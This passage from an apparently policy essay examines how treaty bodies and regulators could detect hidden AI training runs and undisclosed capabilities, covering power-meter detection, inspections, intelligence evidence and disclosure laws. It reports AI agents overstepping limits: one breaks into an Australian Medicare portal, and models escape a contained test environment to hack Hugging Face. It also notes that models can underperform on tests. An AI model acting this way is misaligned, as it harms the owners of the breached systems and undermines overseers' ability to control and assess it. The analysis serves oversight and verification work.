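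A more sensitive power meter might distinguish training from this kind of use. During training, chips usually alternate between heavy calculation and exchanging results, roughly once a second, so the site's power use rises and falls at the same rate. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, developed a method that tracks this pattern. It detected at least 96% of training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1%, when the operator was not trying to hide them.

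Those results come from simulated data. Each observation lasted five minutes, so a 1% false-alarm rate would produce about three false alarms a day at a site with no hidden training. Inspectors would therefore need to consider many observations together. The method detects the rhythm rather than training itself, so other equipment with a similar cycle can trigger it. It also needs an on-site meter that the operator does not control, so it is better suited to checking a known facility than to finding a hidden one.

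The number of operations in a training run is the number of chips multiplied by their speed, the share of that speed they achieve in practice, and the running time. On Parshall's assumptions, an H100 can do about 2 × 10^15 operations a second and achieves 40% of that. A cluster of 1,000 H100s would reach the draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP in about 15 days, while 16 would need about two and a half years. If inspectors can show that 1,000 chips spent a year on training, the total is about 25 times the limit, so the exact efficiency hardly matters.

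But the limit applies to each run, and the owner might say that the chips trained 50 smaller models. Inspectors would need computer logs, the finished model or a well-placed witness to determine whether that was true. The third conclusion therefore usually requires access to the site or to someone who worked there.

The wording of an agreement can make this step unnecessary. Under MIRI's draft, an undeclared cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents is a breach, whatever its owner did with it. If an agreement instead banned only training runs above 10^27 FLOP, investigators would have to prove the size of the run, for which there is the least outside evidence.

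### A reason to inspect or proof of a breach

A flag that is right 3% of the time is useless as proof, since a treaty body that found a breach at every flagged building would be wrong 97% of the time. But it is a very good guide for inspectors. In the earlier example, about 3,300 visits would reach all 100 hidden sites, whereas the same number of visits to randomly chosen buildings would reach about one. For comparison, the US workplace safety agency carries out about 30,000 inspections a year.

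Setting the standard of proof by how much harm each kind of error would do supports this difference. If missing a hidden site is 50 times as bad as an unnecessary visit, an inspection is worthwhile whenever the probability is above 1/51, or about 2%. A wrong finding of breach does far more harm than an unnecessary visit, so it should require a higher probability. According to MIRI, the draft's Executive Council could respond to a confirmed violation by calling for sanctions or requiring a state to give up hardware. The draft would also let states act on "credible evidence" of an attempt to build superintelligence, including, as a last resort, through targeted military strikes. "Credible" could mean anything from plausible to almost certain. Arbitrators have argued for years about the meaning of "clear and convincing evidence", so the parties would be wise to define "credible evidence" before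 anyone relies on it to justify a strike.

Baker and colleagues propose several steps the treaty body could take after an inspection if the evidence is too ambiguous to support a finding of breach. It could ask for clarification, investigate a particular facility more closely, demand more intrusive checks or, in an extreme case, have the state switch off some of its chips during the investigation. They also suggest partial penalties, so that a state could not get away with a serious violation by splitting it into several doubtful ones. Partial penalties are harder to justify than a temporary shutdown, because an innocent state would be punished on evidence that fell short of proof.

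Inspectors could also choose sites at random. If a run uses S sites and inspectors visit a fraction f of all the places that could house one, the chance that they miss every site is (1 − f)^S. In one of Parshall's examples, a run uses 131 sites, and visiting about 2.3% of the candidates gives a 95% chance of finding at least one. If inspectors overlook half of the hidden sites they visit, they need twice as many visits. Random selection has a political advantage, since a visit doesn't imply an accusation.

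### What a refusal would show

A treaty body could follow the same sequence as the *Metal-Tech* tribunal. It would start with a flag, such as an unexplained steady load, and ask the state to account for it. Under MIRI's draft, the state would have five days to respond. If the answer was unsatisfactory, the body would ask to inspect the site and might draw an inference if the state refused.

Baker and colleagues note that refusing an inspection could count as a sign of a violation, as it can in nuclear non-proliferation. The less often innocent states would refuse, the stronger the sign. If, for example, 90% of violators but only 5% of innocent states would refuse, then by the odds formula a refusal would raise the probability of a violation from 3% to 36%, or from 93% to more than 99%. If the building is on a military base, perhaps half of innocent states would refuse, and the 3% would rise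 only to about 5%.

A refusal therefore adds little to a weak red flag when the state has real secrets to protect. Iraq repeatedly obstructed United Nations weapons inspectors in the late 1990s, but the American-led search after the 2003 invasion found no stockpiles of banned weapons. The inference in *Metal-Tech* was stronger because the company had already admitted making the payments and had no comparable reason for silence.

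If a treaty body asked for less information, a refusal would be better evidence of guilt, because an innocent state would have less reason to refuse. The *Metal-Tech* tribunal let the company withhold bank account numbers but not the consultants' names. Inspectors could similarly count chips without reading any code, or use a test that reveals only whether the work complies with the agreement.

An agreement can also require states to keep the records inspectors will later ask for. MIRI's draft would require states to update their chip registers at least every 90 days, give 14 days' notice before moving chips, and obtain a certificate when they destroy any. If 5,000 registered chips were missing and there was neither a transfer notice nor a certificate, the state could hardly blame poor record-keeping. That explanation was more plausible for Metal-Tech, because nobody had told the company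 in 1998 to document every telephone call.

Baker and colleagues also mention making refusal a breach in itself, so that the treaty body would not have to guess what was inside the building. The penalty would be difficult to set. If it is lighter than the penalty for illegal training, a guilty state will refuse. If it is just as heavy, an innocent state may have to choose between exposing military secrets and being punished for illegal training it did not do. A temporary shutdown of the suspected site, which inspectors could confirm from outside, might sometimes be an acceptable compromise.

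### The powers a treaty body would need

A treaty body that relied on red flags would need more power than an arbitral tribunal has, including at least some of the following:

- access to chip sales, customs and electricity records, with a way to check that the state has not altered them
- entry at short notice to places the state has not declared, since a hidden cluster will not be on the register
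- private interviews with staff, and protection for those who report a violation
- authority to order an inspection without the consent of the state under suspicion

MIRI's draft deals with many of these points but is weak on the last one. Any party could request a short-notice "challenge inspection", but an Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, would have to approve it unanimously. As described, either country could block an inspection of itself. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a better rule, under which a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of its executive council votes to stop it, and neither the accuser nor the accused can vote.

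Legal authority to inspect may still not be enough. Baker and colleagues, citing a 2021 source, report that nobody had ever carried out a challenge inspection under the chemical weapons treaty. States may hesitate to make a public accusation that could prove wrong or provoke one in return. This is another reason to rely mainly on routine and random inspections, which don't require an accusation.

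### Evidence the accused cannot see

Some of the best evidence of a secret run might come from spies, intercepted messages or military satellites. In MIRI's draft, the United States and China would use their own intelligence services to monitor compliance and share what they find with the treaty body. Scher and colleagues suggest adopting a rule common in intelligence-sharing agreements, that nobody may pass on information without permission from the agency that supplied it. The rule can apply even to oversight bodies. It protects sources, and agencies would probably share very little without it, but it may leave the treaty body with evidence that it cannot show to the accused state.

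That makes the evidence much harder to test. If an agency reports that a warehouse held 2,000 chips in a given month, the state may be able to show that the warehouse was empty then, but only if someone tells it which warehouse and month. The *EDF* tribunal excluded a recording partly because nobody could authenticate the copy, and a summary of secret intelligence gives the accused even less to examine.

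Secrecy also makes it hard to combine evidence. Two agencies may report the same hidden cluster because both heard about it from the same informant. A treaty body that does not know the sources might count the reports as independent and become far too confident. An agency also chooses what to share and may leave out facts that point to innocence, particularly if its government is a rival of the accused.

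The inference from silence is also weaker. The *Metal-Tech* tribunal could reasonably expect an answer because the company knew exactly which payments it had to explain. If a treaty body says only that it has "information about undeclared computing", an innocent state may not know what to answer, so its failure to explain shows very little.

The safest use of secret intelligence is to decide where to inspect. If inspectors then find the chips, the treaty body can rely on what they saw and need not reveal the informant. If the state refuses entry, the treaty body has only the refusal and the secret report. It could ask independent experts with security clearance to question the intelligence agency on the accused state's behalf, as some national courts do with secret evidence. That would help only if both governments trusted the experts, and the accused state still could not point out mistakes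 that only its own officials would recognise.

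## Could red flags establish an undisclosed AI capability?

A capability is something an AI model can do, such as breaking into a secured computer network without human help. A hidden capability is harder to prove than a secret training run because it has no building or power load of its own. A model may gain a capability without a new training run, for example when an engineer connects it to better software tools. Even the developer may not know about a capability until somebody tests for it.

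The answer also depends on the test. Suppose a model succeeds in 2% of its attempts to break into a practice network. A developer that gives it one attempt will almost certainly record a failure. But if the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 100 is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%. The developer could honestly report that the model nearly always fails, while an attacker who can keep trying has a dangerous tool. Models can also perform below their ability in a test, so a low score proves less than a high one. An agreement on "dangerous hacking ability" would therefore have to specify the tools, the number of attempts and the success rate that counts.

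Baker and colleagues treat checking test results as a separate task from checking how a data centre has used its chips. Inspectors could account for every chip in a country and still not know what the finished models can do.

### Capability, knowledge and duty

To show that a developer wrongly hid a capability, an accuser must prove that the model had it, that the developer knew, and that the developer had a duty to disclose it. Bribery cases similarly raise separate questions about the payment, its purpose and the official's role. Metal-Tech, for example, admitted only the payments.

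Suppose a developer releases a model in March, and in September outside researchers use it to break into a bank's practice network. Their demonstration is direct evidence that the model can do this, at least with their tools. It does not show that the developer knew in March. Showing that would take something like an internal test report or an engineer's message. And if no rule required disclosure, the developer was free to say nothing, as companies do about much of their research.

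Knowledge is probably the hardest of these to prove. In a large company, one engineer may have seen a worrying result that no manager read, so an agreement should define whose knowledge counts. It should also cover a developer that skips an obvious test because it fears the result, much as the American anti-bribery statute covers executives who deliberately avoid learning the truth.

### What outsiders might notice

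| Indicator | What it might mean | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Internal models much stronger than public ones | The developer has capabilities it has not announced | Testing and securing a new model takes time |
| Unexplained research results | An undisclosed model produced them | Talented staff, outside help or heavy use of a public model |
| Tighter security or new specialist staff | The developer has found something dangerous | Fear of theft, or customers' demands |
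| Conflicting test results | The developer tested weakly or reported selectively | Different tools, numbers of attempts or model versions |
| An incident | The model can do what it did | The developer did not expect it |
| Staff testimony | The developer knew | Rumour, or honest disagreement about risk |

Events in 2026 show how much outsiders can learn from such signs, though none establishes that a company concealed a capability. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, cited more than two dozen sources on the internal debates at two leading AI developers. The sources said that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones and had struggled to make them safe enough to release. This gap alone is very weak evidence of concealment. Most developers are testing a newer model than the one they sell, so honest and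 dishonest companies would both show a gap, and the likelihood ratio is close to 1. The gap would be much stronger evidence if a developer had assured a regulator that its public model was its best.

Research output can be better evidence, because it shows the least a model can do. Mills also reports that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of the company's Claude model to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had been unsolved for more than 150 years. Outsiders knew that the model existed and had a striking example of its ability. But a finished proof does not show how much the human contributed, and mathematical skill is only indirect evidence of skill at hacking or biology.

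Changes in security are harder to interpret. Anthropic told Axios, which published Mills's report, that it had delayed pre-training for a recent model to allow for more security. The delay might suggest that the company expected a powerful model. It cannot show that the company had already found a dangerous capability in that model, because pre-training is the first main stage of training and the model did not exist yet. Treating better security as a red flag would also give developers a reason not to improve it.

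Incidents are usually the strongest evidence of capability, because nobody has to argue about whether the test was realistic. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a contained testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The incident is good evidence of what the models could do, but poor evidence that OpenAI already knew, since a developer that expected an escape would probably have secured the environment better.

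Employees could say what their company knew. But the people who spoke to Mills were anonymous, so outsiders can't question them, and several may have been repeating what they heard in the same meetings. They mostly described a general difficulty in controlling the models rather than a specific capability their employer was hiding. An employee with a dated test report would be a far better witness. There may be few such people, because only a handful of researchers may have seen a particular test result, whereas a hidden data centre needs builders and suppliers.

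These indicators also overlap, because one unusually strong new model could produce a gap, surprising research, tighter security and worried staff at a company that was hiding nothing. Together they may make it very likely that the model is powerful while providing little evidence of concealment. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) examines the related problem of detecting AI systems operating outside human control, and finds that many of the most revealing traces, such as a developer's internal logs, are not public.

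### The Medicare portal breach

An OpenAI agent's breach of an Australian government website left an unusually detailed record. The timeline in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) draws on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released after a senator asked for them:

- On 19 June an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, was researching medical spending. It hacked into a portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data.
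- By 12 August OpenAI's security team had documented the breach, after a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs".
- On 10 September OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address for security tips from the public.
- On 11 September the agency's staff found the email, and on 15 September they confirmed the vulnerability. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email.

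The Australian prime minister said OpenAI had taken "way too long" to reveal the breach (Kobie, 2026).

The breach is direct evidence that the agent could break into that portal. The documents also show that OpenAI knew of the breach by 12 August, and outsiders can rarely establish such a date. Nothing in the timeline shows that the security team knew in June. The size of the review could plausibly explain the first eight weeks, but not the next four. During those four weeks, OpenAI may have been checking what the agent had done or working through other incidents from the same review.

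There were also green flags. OpenAI reported the breach itself and offered to brief the agency and supply evidence. A company trying to keep the breach secret would have had little reason to report it. The public inbox was a poor place to report that the company's own agent had broken in, but it is a normal place to report a vulnerability. The record supports a complaint about delay much better than an accusation of concealment. Whether the delay broke a rule depends on what the law required.

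### What developers already have to disclose

California's frontier AI law, which took effect in January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The heaviest duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. Under California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), these large developers must:

- publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and follow it
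- publish a summary of their risk assessments when they release a new model
- send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, normally every three months

All developers above the computing threshold must also report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, though the law excuses reasonable statements made in good faith.

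The summaries on internal use matter most here because they cover models that the public never sees. If an employee produced a test report that a summary had left out, the state could compare the two. Journalists and other governments could not, because the summaries are confidential. CalMatters (2025) reported that incident reports are also closed to public records requests, and that the state will not publish its first report on them before 2027.

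Much also falls outside California's law, which defines catastrophic risk as a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A critical safety incident generally involves death, injury or harm of that kind, or a model that deceives its developer in a way that makes catastrophe more likely. The state said the Hugging Face hack did not meet the reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). On the published facts, the Medicare breach probably would not either, so OpenAI's delay can't be judged against the 15-day limit. After the Hugging Face hack, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*).

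It can even be unclear which developers the law covers, because they don't have to publish how much computing power they used. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* (2026) names only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known to be above the threshold in January 2026. New York and Illinois have since enacted similar laws, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

A written promise makes a company's silence easier to judge, as a dispute over OpenAI's framework shows. In May 2026 the company published a framework that said it would assign each new model a risk tier for four dangers, including loss of control. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI then released three models without publishing any tiers. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that this broke the law. OpenAI said it was confident that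 it had complied, and that a different internal framework remained the basis of its approach. The watchdog replied that the other framework does not assess loss of control.

Without the May document, nobody could have said which assessment was missing. But the missing tiers are not evidence of a hidden capability, because OpenAI had openly given its latest model the highest risk rating for cyberattacks under the other framework. The dispute also shows a weakness in the law. Because the law lets developers write their own rules and then penalises them for breaking those rules, a cautious company has a reason to promise as little as it can.

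California has also used its power to demand evidence, serving a subpoena on OpenAI in September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). In November it sued, alleging that the company had knowingly tested advanced models without adequate safeguards (California Attorney General's Office, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). The state also accuses OpenAI of stonewalling its investigations (Johnson, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, 2026). These are allegations, but if the state proved that OpenAI had held back documents it was legally required to produce, that would be a much better basis for an adverse inference than public silence.

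The European Union's AI Act goes further in some respects. According to CSET, providers of the most advanced general-purpose models must evaluate them, assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents, and keep the models secure. A voluntary code of practice adds detail. Developers that sign it must submit a safety report before releasing a model and update it as risks change, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. They must also report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity (Future of Life Institute, 2025). A report due before release is less useful for models that stay inside the company, but California's summaries do cover such models.

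The EU could not enforce these duties until 2 August 2026. Gao (2026) explains in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* that the EU's AI Office can now demand documents, evaluate models itself, order changes and impose fines. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) gives the maximum fine as 3% of global turnover or €15 million. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August and has opened a channel for whistleblowers. But according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026), the office's evaluation unit had only 36 staff when the powers took effect. Gao also quotes Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, complaining that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face hack from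 a company blog post.

### Would a duty to test work like proof of services?

The missing proof of services counted heavily against Metal-Tech because honest work on that scale should have left some trace. A missing capability test is weaker evidence if nobody had to run it. Suppose a treaty body thinks there is a 10% chance that a developer is hiding a hacking capability, and the developer has no results from a standard hacking test. If the test was optional, perhaps 60% of honest developers and 90% of those hiding something would have no results. Missing results are then 1.5 times as likely from a developer hiding something as from an honest one, and the probability rises only to 14%. If the test was compulsory, perhaps only 5% of honest developers would have no results. With the same 90% for those hiding something, missing results are 18 times as likely from them, and the probability rises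 to 67%.

The second figure is probably too high, because a developer with something to hide would run a weak test, with few attempts and poor tools, and file a reassuring result rather than leave the file empty. The duty would therefore have to specify the test conditions and require the developer to keep the full logs. California's law does neither, because it lets developers choose their own methods and its five-year retention rule covers only information that they cut from published documents.

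An inspector can retest an AI capability if the developer has kept the model, whereas nobody can recreate a report that a consultant may have written in 1998. Keeping the model may therefore matter even more than keeping the paperwork. The inspector would need to confirm that the model was the version the developer had used, since the developer could hand over a weaker one.

Repeating a test later cannot show what the developer knew at the time. If inspectors find a hacking capability using 2028 tools, a developer that tested the model properly in 2026 may have honestly missed it. The original logs are the best evidence of what the developer knew, so a good rule would require keeping both the logs and the model.

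No list of compulsory tests can cover a capability that nobody has thought of. A developer might also stop looking beyond the list if every discovery created a new duty to report. One remedy is lighter penalties for developers that promptly report an unexpected capability, and heavier ones for those that ignored obvious warnings.

Even with a strict duty, a missing result would not prove that the model had the capability, since the developer may have been careless or short of time. But failing to run or record a compulsory test could itself be a breach, as failing to declare a cluster would be under MIRI's draft treaty. A regulator could then penalise the developer without proving what the test would have found, and could order a supervised test.
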